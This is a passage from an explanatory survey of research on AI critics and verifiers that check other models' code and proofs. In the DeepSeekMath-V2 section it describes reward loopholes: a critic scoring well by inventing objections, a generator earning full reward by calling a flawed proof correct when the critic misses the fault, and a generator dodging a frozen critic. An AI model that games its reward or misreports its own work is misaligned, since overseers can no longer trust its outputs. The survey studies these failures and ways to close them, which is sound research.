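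The critics did not significantly help contractors with difficult competition problems. Contractors received one program that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The team suspects the critics didn't help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a passing program, whereas the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The team also did not test whether training ChatGPT on ratings made with the critic's help would improve the code it writes.

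### Rewards based on the revised answer

Human ratings are expensive, and raters can prefer a persuasive critique to an accurate one. In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues instead rewarded a small critic for the quality of the generator's revision. A computer can calculate this reward when the generator is writing a program that has tests or solving a problem with a known answer.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) filtered training critiques by how often they led to correct revisions. GPT-4o wrote critiques of flawed solutions to mathematics problems, often with hints about where the error was. The generator then revised each solution ten times, and the team kept a critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. This filter removes critiques that rarely help, including some where the generator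 finds the answer without using the critique.

A critic trained on these examples raised the generator's accuracy from 54.8% to 63.3% on school problems and from 17.2% to 24.3% on competition problems. Xi and colleagues also trained a generator to correct its own answers without written critiques, which reached 60.1% and 24.2%. The separate critic had a clearer advantage when the final answer was a majority vote over five attempts, with 75.4% against 67.2% on school problems and 30.7% against 26.1% on competition problems. The generator and critic came from two different 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and much of the critic's skill came from GPT-4o.

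*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a critic without a stronger teacher model. The method, CTRL, starts the generator and the critic from the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and trains only the critic. The critic receives a programming problem and the generator's program, and writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The generator then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

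At first, helpful critiques are too rare for this reward to teach much. The method therefore begins by running the flawed programs and giving the model hints based on the results, such as the exact error message. The model writes better critiques with these hints, then trains to produce them without the hints. This stage made its verdicts more accurate, but its critiques did not lead to more correct programs than the untrained model's critiques did.

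In the second stage, the critic writes a group of critiques of the same program, and the generator makes one revision for each. Training then compares the rewards within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R(y_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $y_i$ is the program revised after critique $i$, $R(y_i)$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a critique more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one critique in a group of four leads to a passing program, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for the successful critique and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing from the group. The critic therefore learns only from programs for which at least one of its critiques already leads to a successful revision.

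The table shows how the critics performed on CodeContests, a collection of difficult competition problems, with the original Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Critic | Correct after one revision | Wrong program made right | Right program made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained copy of the generator | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
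| Untrained copy with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Critiques from the untrained copy broke nearly as many programs as they fixed. After training, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained copy did with them. GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more programs than the trained critic's but broke more than twice as many correct ones. Five rounds of criticism with CTRL raised the generator's accuracy to 16.24%, about double its original level.

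The critic was less useful elsewhere. One round raised accuracy from 30.5% to 33.2% on a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on a set of easier ones. With GPT-4o as the generator, CTRL raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on the recent problems, GPT-4o reached 33.4% with CTRL and 35.4% with the untrained Qwen critic. Some of what the critic learned may therefore help only on certain problems or with the generator it trained with.

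The reward also does not depend on whether the critique is true. A critic can earn it by pointing out the bug or by proposing an entirely different program. Programs revised with CTRL's help were less similar to the originals (average similarity 0.313) than programs revised after ordinary self-criticism (0.482). Xie and colleagues think the critic is more willing to recommend major changes where they are needed. That is good for the finished program, but someone who wants to know where the original went wrong may learn little from it.

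*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes rewarding the critic only if its feedback identifies a real weakness, the generator follows the feedback, and the revision improves the aspect criticised. A good final answer alone isn't enough, because the generator might have improved it without the critic's help. The method also alternates between training the critic and training the generator, so that the critic's feedback stays suited to the generator's current abilities.

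### A critic and a generator trained against each other

In *RLAC*, the critic and generator have opposing goals. The critic names one error, and an external validator checks whether it is real. If the validator confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

One objection can take the place of a long list of checks because an output is entirely correct only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail. The goal of training is

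$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where $s$ is the task, $a$ the output and $c$ the check that the critic chooses. $R$ is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. The critic tries to make the average as low as possible by choosing checks that fail, and the generator tries to raise it by leaving nothing to find.

For short biographies, the generator and critic started from the same Qwen3 checkpoint and were then trained with separate weights. In each round, the generator wrote ten biographies of each person, and the critic pointed out four possible errors in each biography. Training made the generator more likely to write biographies like those that survived, and the critic more likely to raise objections like those the validator confirmed. The critic therefore trained on errors the generator was currently making, whereas CriticGPT had trained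 mostly on bugs that people had inserted.

With the 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, false facts per biography fell from 12.0 to 3.0, and correct facts rose from 22.5 to 24.3. The share of correct facts increased from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checks every fact reached 86.7%, but it needed about 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for *RLAC*. In programming, *RLAC* raised a Qwen2.5-Coder model's average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with a fixed set of tests for each problem gave 55.9 and took about 40 times as many test runs as *RLAC*.

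The researchers also froze the critic's weights to see whether its training contributed to these results. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the few kinds of test that this critic proposed. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. In biographies by the smaller Qwen3 model, the generator responded to a frozen critic by writing less, which reduced false facts but also reduced correct facts from 19.6 to 17.8. With the trained critic, correct facts rose to 21.6.

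These results mainly measure the generator, and a critic that helps in training is not necessarily a good reviewer. The method depends on the validator to reject the biography critic's many false alarms. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, the generator became slightly less accurate than it had been before training. For a task without a reliable outside check, such as judging a long argument, a developer would need some other way to tell which objections are real.

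### Whether training to check improves answering

If the critic and generator share weights, training the critic also changes the generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) studied this effect in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues used the same weights for both tasks, as Saunders and colleagues did.

At each training step, the model answers a set of mathematics problems, and a program marks the answers against a key. The training procedure selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from different problems. The model then judges each answer and receives a reward when its verdict is correct. It gets no reward for solving the problem, and it doesn't have to locate errors or explain its verdict.

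The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, training alternated between answering and checking.

| Model size | Trained only to answer | Trained only to check | Trained alternately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

The models trained only to check were about as accurate as those trained to answer, and their solutions were shorter, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise when its reasoning was likely to be wrong and had stopped making useless checks. To test this, they gave models partial solutions with inserted mistakes, and the model trained to check recovered most often.

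The averages include one large loss for training to check. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the largest model got 11.7% right after training to check and 18.1% after training to answer. Training to answer was also a rather weak baseline for the smallest model. With a majority vote over many attempts, it raised accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems only from 52.2% to 54.2%, while training to check raised it to 55.2%.

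Chen and colleagues also argue that learning to answer does not teach a model to check. They had each model judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge was 45.6% before either kind of training, 46.0% after training to answer, and 62.3% after training to check. For the largest model, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so the two kinds of training gave almost the same result. The contrast may therefore be weaker in bigger models, but the team did not test any above 7 billion parameters.

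Training on both tasks gave the best average at two of the three model sizes. The team also tried training on checking for 400 steps and then on answering for 600, the order Shao and colleagues used for the two roles in DeepSeekMath-V2. At every size, this did slightly worse than alternating between the tasks, but it beat training only on answering in the two smaller models.

The training procedure leaves out any problem on which all of the model's sampled answers are wrong, because such problems usually exceed its current ability. This is sensible if the aim is steady progress, but the model then gets no practice at rejecting answers to the problems it most consistently gets wrong.

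## False alarms and the second check on reports

A critic that has learned to report more errors may also report more false ones. If a generator acts on a false report, it may introduce mistakes into correct work. Developers therefore need to know how often critics report false errors, and whether another run of a model can remove those reports before the generator acts on them.

### Why a critic objects to sound work

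Asking a critic for a repair can make it more likely to reject correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs with a description of what each program should do. With the shortest prompt, the models only had to judge whether the program met the description. With a longer one, they also had to explain their answer, and with the fullest one, they had to add a corrected program if the answer was no. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% with the fullest prompt. The effect was much weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose rejection rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1%.

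The fullest prompt asked GPT-4o for the verdict before the explanation, so a bad explanation cannot have led it to reject a program. Merely asking for an explanation and a fix must have changed the verdict. One possible cause is that chat assistants tend to accept the premise of a request, and a request for a fix suggests that something is broken. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) proposes a prompt that doesn't ask for a fix and has the model list what the description requires, then check the program against each item.

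Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48.2% were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that was not in the description, 13.2% were claims of a boundary error, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

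Current models raise far fewer false alarms, and some of the old false alarms were probably real bugs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The tests published with one of the collections defined their checks but never ran them, so faulty programs had been labelled correct. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit. With the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under the fullest prompt, against an average of 60.7% in the original study. With corrected labels and each distinct program counted once, they rejected 5.9% under the fullest prompt and 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

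That difference is small compared with the benefit of the longer report. Farrag estimates that in 100 programs, ten of them faulty, asking for an explanation and a fix adds about two false rejections and yields about nine fixes that pass the tests.

### Longer reports and how to choose their length

The more comments a report contains, the more likely it is to include both the real error and a false alarm. If each comment independently has a 20% chance of being false, a report with four comments has a 59% chance of containing at least one false alarm. McAleese and colleagues observed both effects in their work on CriticGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

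Contractors rated whether each critique contained at least one nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint, and whether it contained at least one "fake problem". On natural errors in ChatGPT's code, critiques by people had the fewest of both, followed by joint reviews by people and CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high". In one published example, CriticGPT criticized a short encryption program for the name under which it imported a library and for not using a tag that shows whether someone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is invented but don't say which, and a reader who doesn't know the library would have trouble telling.

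The search procedure that forces CriticGPT to comment on further passages, called Force Sampling Beam Search, lets developers choose how many false alarms to accept. The software inserts the marker that opens a quotation, samples four critiques from there, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best two. It then adds another marker to the end of both, samples four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two. After three of these further rounds, it has produced 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques of various lengths. From all of them it picks the one with the highest value of

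$$\text{reward score}+b\times\text{number of highlighted passages}$$

where $b$ is a bonus that the developer sets. Suppose one critique highlights two passages and has a reward score of 1.5, while another highlights five and scores 0.9. With a bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.1.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT highlighted an average of two, three, four or five passages, and made the four-passage setting their standard. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting. The reward score is only a prediction of how contractors would rate a critique. Critiques with high scores did contain fewer invented problems, but a false alarm that would convince a contractor can still get a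 high score.

For a later code reviewer, OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They judge a comment by its expected benefit. If $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves by catching a real bug, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the further cost of a false alarm, the reviewer should make comments with a high value of

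$$pS-V-(1-p)F$$

Suppose a missed bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a reviewer's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only ten minutes to deal with, the chance has to exceed 75%. A reviewer should therefore report a doubtful bug if it would be serious, but not if it would be trivial.

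Better information can improve precision and recall together. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers accept more false alarms from the automatic checks used to train a code generator, where no programmer has to read them.

### How a single entry can fail

An entry may point to the right sentence but misdescribe the error in it. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), four models wrote structured reports on the same answers, and GPT-4 sorted each entry into one of seven categories, one for good entries and six for faulty ones. Human annotators had weighted each category by how serious the fault is. The examples in the table refer to the train solution, in which step 2 gives a speed of 74 km/h instead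 of 72.

| Fault in the entry | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It flags sound text | 5 | "The distance in step 1 is wrong" |
| Its description of the error is wrong | 4 | "Step 2 should multiply, not divide" |
| Its suggestion is wrong or causes a new error | 4 | "Change the speed to 76 km/h" |
| It gives the wrong type | 2 | The entry calls the slip in step 2 a missing step |
| It gives the wrong severity | 1 | The entry calls the slip negligible |
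| Its suggestion is reasonable but does not help | 1 | "Show the division in step 2 in full" |

Adding up the weights gives each report a total, and a lower total means a better report. To train a critic, Lan and colleagues paired reports whose totals differed by more than 5. GPT-4 had written some of the reports it was checking, and the team recognised that its classifications could be wrong. They therefore had four small models revise each answer 32 times using each report, and kept a pair only if the report with the lower total also led to better revisions on average.

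With this extra filter, reinforcement learning raised the quality of the critic's reports from 5.71 to 6.07 on a ten-point scale. When training relied on GPT-4's classifications alone, quality fell to 4.84. GPT-4 also assigned these scores, with reports annotated by people for reference.

Another weakness of the total is that it doesn't count errors the critic missed, so an empty report scores zero, the same as a perfect one. The revisions partly make up for this because an empty report gives the reviser nothing to work with.

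### Removing false entries

Developers can require a critic to give more evidence for each error it reports. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires the critic to quote the exact text, explain why the claim fails, and show how the failure defeats a conclusion the proof needs. It also bars the critic from reporting a gap that a competent grader could fill without a new idea.

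Another option is to delete entries afterwards. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a system from Alibaba in which one agent explores a code base and comments on a proposed change. A separate run then checks each comment with access only to the change, so the agent's earlier reasoning can't influence the check. This run can delete comments that the change directly contradicts, but it can't add any. Keeping doubtful comments protects recall, but false claims about other files also survive because the run has no access to those files.

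A filter also makes mistakes. *HalluJudge* (2026) tested a model that looks for invented comments in code reviews at the software company Atlassian, and its best methods had a precision and recall of 0.85. So about 15% of the comments these methods flagged were not invented, and they missed about 15% of the invented ones.

For code, automated tests can filter out some false alarms. Jin and Chen run both the original program and the critic's proposed fix on a set of tests, and can overturn the critic's rejection if the fix fails or behaves the same as the original. When Farrag applied this filter using the benchmarks' own tests, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections.

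### Rewarding a critic for real errors

Written proofs have no tests to run, so a critic of proofs has to learn from people's judgments. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems. They had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. The critic's report has to predict this score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the critic predicts $s'$, the critic's score reward is

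$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

A format reward, which is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 if it does not, multiplies this number.

Neither reward depends on whether the problems a report describes are real. Suppose the fourth step of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the experts give the proof a score of 0. One report overlooks the division, objects to a valid second step, and predicts 0. Its reward is 1 − |0 − 0| = 1. Another report finds the division but predicts 0.5, so its reward is 0.5. Training on these rewards would favour the report with the invented objection.

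Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, a further check on whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the critic's reports, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict their grades. A report gets 0 if all of its objections are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are right, or if there are none, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains inaccurate statements or its score doesn't match its findings. The critic's reward then became

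$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the example, the report with the invented objection now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The report that found the division earns 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because a score of 0.5 does not match a fatal error. A report that finds the division and predicts 0 earns the full reward of 1.

The average grade of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and the critic had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the rise may have come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts, rather than from it inventing fewer errors. Grades from experts would have been stronger evidence.

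The meta-verifier also has to accept any report that finds no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. This does little harm during the critic's training, because a critic that predicts 1 for a worthless proof gets a score reward of 0. Other designs check for missed errors. The prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) tells the second checker to consider, for each step the critic passed, whether the critic missed an error. Kong and colleagues give their meta-verifier an expert's notes on the proof and tell it not to grade the proof again. It compares the report with the notes to find missed and invented errors, and its judgments are used as rewards for training critics. This check is more reliable than one without notes, but it works only for proofs that an expert has marked.

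### Rewarding the generator for an honest assessment

To cure the generator of overrating its own proofs, Shao and colleagues had it write a proof $Y$ followed by an assessment $Z$ in the critic's format, with a reward for both:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_Y$ is the critic's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own score is to the critic's. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming the format is correct and any problems the generator reports in its proof are real.

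| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, score 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Admits the problems, score 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims to be correct, score 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | Admits the problems, score 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims to be correct, score 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for disclosing a fault than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it, but only if the critic detects the fault. If the critic passes a false proof, the generator gets the full reward by declaring the proof correct.

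### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts took longer to score new proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated runs of their models. The critic writes $n$ independent reports on a proof. The meta-verifier runs $m$ checks on each report that found problems, and the report counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings. The proof receives the lowest score given in any report if at least $k$ valid reports gave that score.

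Suppose $n$ is 8, $m$ is 5 and $k$ is 2, and three of the eight reports give a proof 0. If at least two of these three are each confirmed by at least three of five checks, the proof gets the label 0. If only one is confirmed, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert. A proof gets the label 1 only if no reported problem is confirmed.

Repeating the reports makes it more likely that at least one catches a real error, and the majority checks remove invented ones. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. The main risk is that all $n$ reports miss an error. The procedure then labels the proof correct, and the critic learns from that label to accept the error.

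### One model writing and checking

For the hardest problems, a single final model wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 reports on each proof. In every round, the software selected the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and chose eight reports on each, preferably reports describing flaws. The model wrote a new proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its reports, for a total of 512 new proofs per round. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 of its checks.

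Even a low false alarm rate would often keep a sound proof from passing all 64 checks. If the model wrongly rejected a sound proof 1% of the time, and its checks were independent, the proof would pass all 64 only about 53% of the time. At a rate of 5%, it would pass about 4% of the time. Every problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, so false alarms on those proofs must have been rare.

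Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. Both olympiad scores were high enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues did not report results for the same search with a critic trained without meta-verification, so we can't tell how much the second check contributed.

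*Stellar Colosseum* (September 2026) describes a multi-agent system for open research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The system runs several independent reviews of the parts of a proof and then of the whole, because sections that look sound separately may use a term in different senses or leave out a case. It merges duplicate objections and keeps the distinct ones. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject a proof, however many reviews find no error, so the system doesn't take a vote. This guards against errors that most reviews miss, but a single convincing false alarm can send a sound proof back for revision.

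### Whether a second check only moves the problem

If a critic wrongly rejects a valid step, another instance with the same weights may make the same mistake. A third instance checking the second would have the same weakness. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a stated problem is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. The critic has to search the whole proof, while the meta-verifier can go straight to the disputed step. Marro and colleagues rely on the same difference when they give their checker only a fixed budget for judging each critique.

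Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a similar idea on people and on models. On school mathematics questions, people gave the right answer 66.3% of the time on their own, 82.5% after comparing two other people's answers, and 90.6% after also comparing two critiques of those answers. Some of this gain comes from combining more people's work, since a majority vote among people who had compared only the answers, with the same total effort, reached 86.6%. On an English reading test, the vote did as well as the added comparison of critiques, at about 61%.

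Models gained much less. On mathematics problems it often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B was right 31.7% of the time at first, 34.6% after a critique and 35.2% after a critique of critiques. When both inputs it compared were wrong, it almost never found the right answer at either level. These were small models from 2024 without special training for the task, and they had to choose an answer, whereas a meta-verifier judges a particular objection. The results therefore don't refute Shao and colleagues, but they suggest that models may need training before a second check helps them as it helps people.

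Even if Shao and colleagues are right, their argument covers only false alarms. A second check of reported problems can't find an error that the generator and every run of the critic missed.

When an objection can be written as code and run, it can be checked without another model. *Veritas* (2026) uses a model to look for defects in the programs that grade AI agents on benchmarks. Each finding must cite a file and line that contain the code it describes. The system drops any finding open to doubt, which is the reverse of Alibaba's rule, and counts a finding as confirmed only after running a counterexample against the real grading program. As a control, the researchers gave the model one correct program and one with a planted defect. It reported nothing in the correct program and found the defect in the other.

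## From error report to revision and acceptance

After a second check removes some of the false entries from a report, the generator can use the remaining ones to improve the draft. The critic then has to read the new draft, because a revision can leave an error in place or introduce another. A developer who builds this loop must decide when the generator may reject an objection and how many clean reports a draft needs before the loop accepts it.

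### The steps of the loop

Systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly this procedure:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The critic reads the task and the draft and returns an error report.
3. A further run deletes entries about errors that do not exist. Many systems skip this step.
4. The generator reads the task, its draft and the report, and decides whether each objection is right.
5. The generator writes a new draft, and the loop returns to step 2.
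6. The loop stops when a draft has passed enough checks or when it reaches a limit on rounds or cost.

Suppose the critic's first report correctly objects to the speed of 74 km/h in the train solution. The generator should accept this, change the speed to 72 km/h and recalculate the time. The critic then reviews the corrected draft and objects that nothing justifies using the same speed for the longer distance. This is a false alarm, because the problem says that the speed is constant. A generator that had to act on every objection might spoil a correct step. Huang and Yang let their generator disagree, but encourage it to rewrite the disputed passage so that the critic is less likely to misunderstand it again. In this example, the generator could keep the calculation and add a reminder that the speed is constant. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where an author may clarify a passage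 that a referee has misjudged.

A developer can also put objections to a vote. Chang and colleagues have their critic write several critiques of the same sentence, and keep an edit only if more than half of the critiques support it. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, moving from one critique to five raised precision from 47.6% to 53.8% and left recall at about 42%. With two critiques, both had to agree, which raised precision to 55.2% but lowered recall to 36.7%. This method suits small, separate edits, but would be harder to apply to a proof, where two critiques may lead to repairs that don't fit together.

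Any revision also makes earlier checks out of date. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks a mathematical solution in two directions. A backward check tests the final answer against the conditions of the problem, and a forward check follows the reasoning from claim to claim. The loop accepts a solution only if the same version passes both, so a solution revised after the forward check must pass the backward check again. If a solution fails because the check was badly designed, the system rewrites the check and leaves the solution alone.

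Loops also differ in what they return when they run out of rounds. Zou and colleagues' loop may return its latest draft even if it has not passed. Huang and Yang's rejects a solution if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. A user who can't check the work is better off with a rejection, unless the system clearly marks the draft as unaccepted.

### The Olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang reported the best-known result for a loop in which one model fills every role. They ran their loop on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems without web search, code or other tools.

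Huang and Yang prompt the generator to value rigour above reaching a final answer and, if it can't find a complete solution, to present only the partial results it can prove. The first drafts were mostly poor, so the model reviews and improves its own draft before the critic sees it. This gives it a second budget of thinking tokens, and they saw clear improvement at this stage. The critic then writes its report, an optional further run deletes mistaken entries, and the generator revises. The critic reads each new draft. When one seems ready, the critic checks it five times, and the loop accepts it only if it passes every time.

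The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each model, or 83% (the paper gives 85.7%, which is six-sevenths). Selecting the best of 32 solutions had given GPT-5 a score of 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 only 21.4%. All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt used the false premise that every tile in a grid lies entirely to one side of certain uncovered squares.

An outside test gave a similar result. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

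These gains are large, but they don't show how much the critic contributed. The prompt, the early self-improvement and the repeated revisions may all have helped, and Huang and Yang did not test the loop with each one removed. They also ran the procedure an unspecified number of times on each problem, so it probably used more computation than 32 samples, and certainly used it differently. Gemini first solved two of the problems with a hint about the method, such as trying induction. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

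Huang and Yang did not measure the critic's accuracy, but they judged from long use that it seldom missed a critical error and that another run would very likely catch one it had missed. When it reported a critical error, the passage almost always needed some revision, even if the error was less serious than reported. It sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would object to.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

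Requiring five passes makes sense if the critic misses errors by chance. If each check independently has a 30% chance of missing a real error, all five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose that the model can't see 10% of errors at all, however often it looks, and misses the others 30% of the time. The share of errors that survive five checks is

$$0.1+0.9\times0.3^5\approx0.102$$

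or about 10.2%, nearly all of it from the invisible errors. Repeated checks also cost some sound work. If each check wrongly flags a sound solution 10% of the time, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of sound solutions pass all five.

| Checks required | Errors that survive if all are visible | Errors that survive if 10% are invisible | Sound solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% | 73% |
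| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% | 35% |

On these assumptions, going from five checks to ten removes almost no further errors but rejects many more sound solutions. Real checks are also less independent than assumed. Mahmud's critics of hardware code, for example, gave the same verdict in all five attempts on more than 90% of programs.

A flagged solution usually goes back for revision, so a false alarm often leads only to another round of revision. But more rounds give the critic more chances to pass a flawed draft. If a loop submits 20 flawed drafts to the full five checks, and each draft has a 0.24% chance of passing all five, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5%. A developer who lets the loop run longer on hard problems should therefore expect more false acceptances on those problems, even if the critic is no less accurate on them.

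### When revision makes answers worse

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express the effect of revision on accuracy as

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d$$

Revision helps only if $p$ is less than $r/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $d$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, the threshold is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. A generator that is right 60% of the time then gains 5 percentage points, while one that is right 90% of the time loses 2.5 points.

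The formula helps explain the poor results that Huang and colleagues reported in 2023. GPT-4 initially scored 95.5% on school mathematics, so its score could rise only if it was more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Weaker models also did badly, so a high starting score was not the only cause. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round and 36.5% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, and the researchers think that asking for a review made the model more likely to choose another option.

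The prompt's wording made a large difference. Llama-2 scored 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems and 58.0% when asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. Both scores were below that of its first attempt.

Earlier studies had reported gains partly because their loops used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Such a loop never revises a right answer, so $d$ is zero and accuracy can't fall. When Huang and colleagues allowed this, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics. Without it, the score fell slightly.

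Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In one test of Self-Refine, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The feedback stated this requirement, and the share of words used rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 81.8% without revision. Revising those answers lowered the share to 75.1%.

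Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into conditions for a fair test. The generator must start with the best prompt and information available, and the loop must not use correct answers that a real user would lack. If the critic can search the web, for instance, the generator should be able to search before it writes. To claim that the loop is better than other methods, researchers must also compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of compute.

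Kamoi and colleagues found that, in studies published up to May 2024, prompting alone worked mainly on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. Another is the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24 and one calculation checks the answer. Training worked more widely, but most methods that trained on written feedback needed more than 100,000 examples.

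### What newer models have changed

Prompted self-correction now helps more often than it did in 2023. Zou and colleagues tried Self-Refine on 170 competition problems with newer models, some with long reasoning turned on. Each model revised its first answer for up to three rounds. The table also includes their own two-way checks, which the same model ran with tools for exact calculation.

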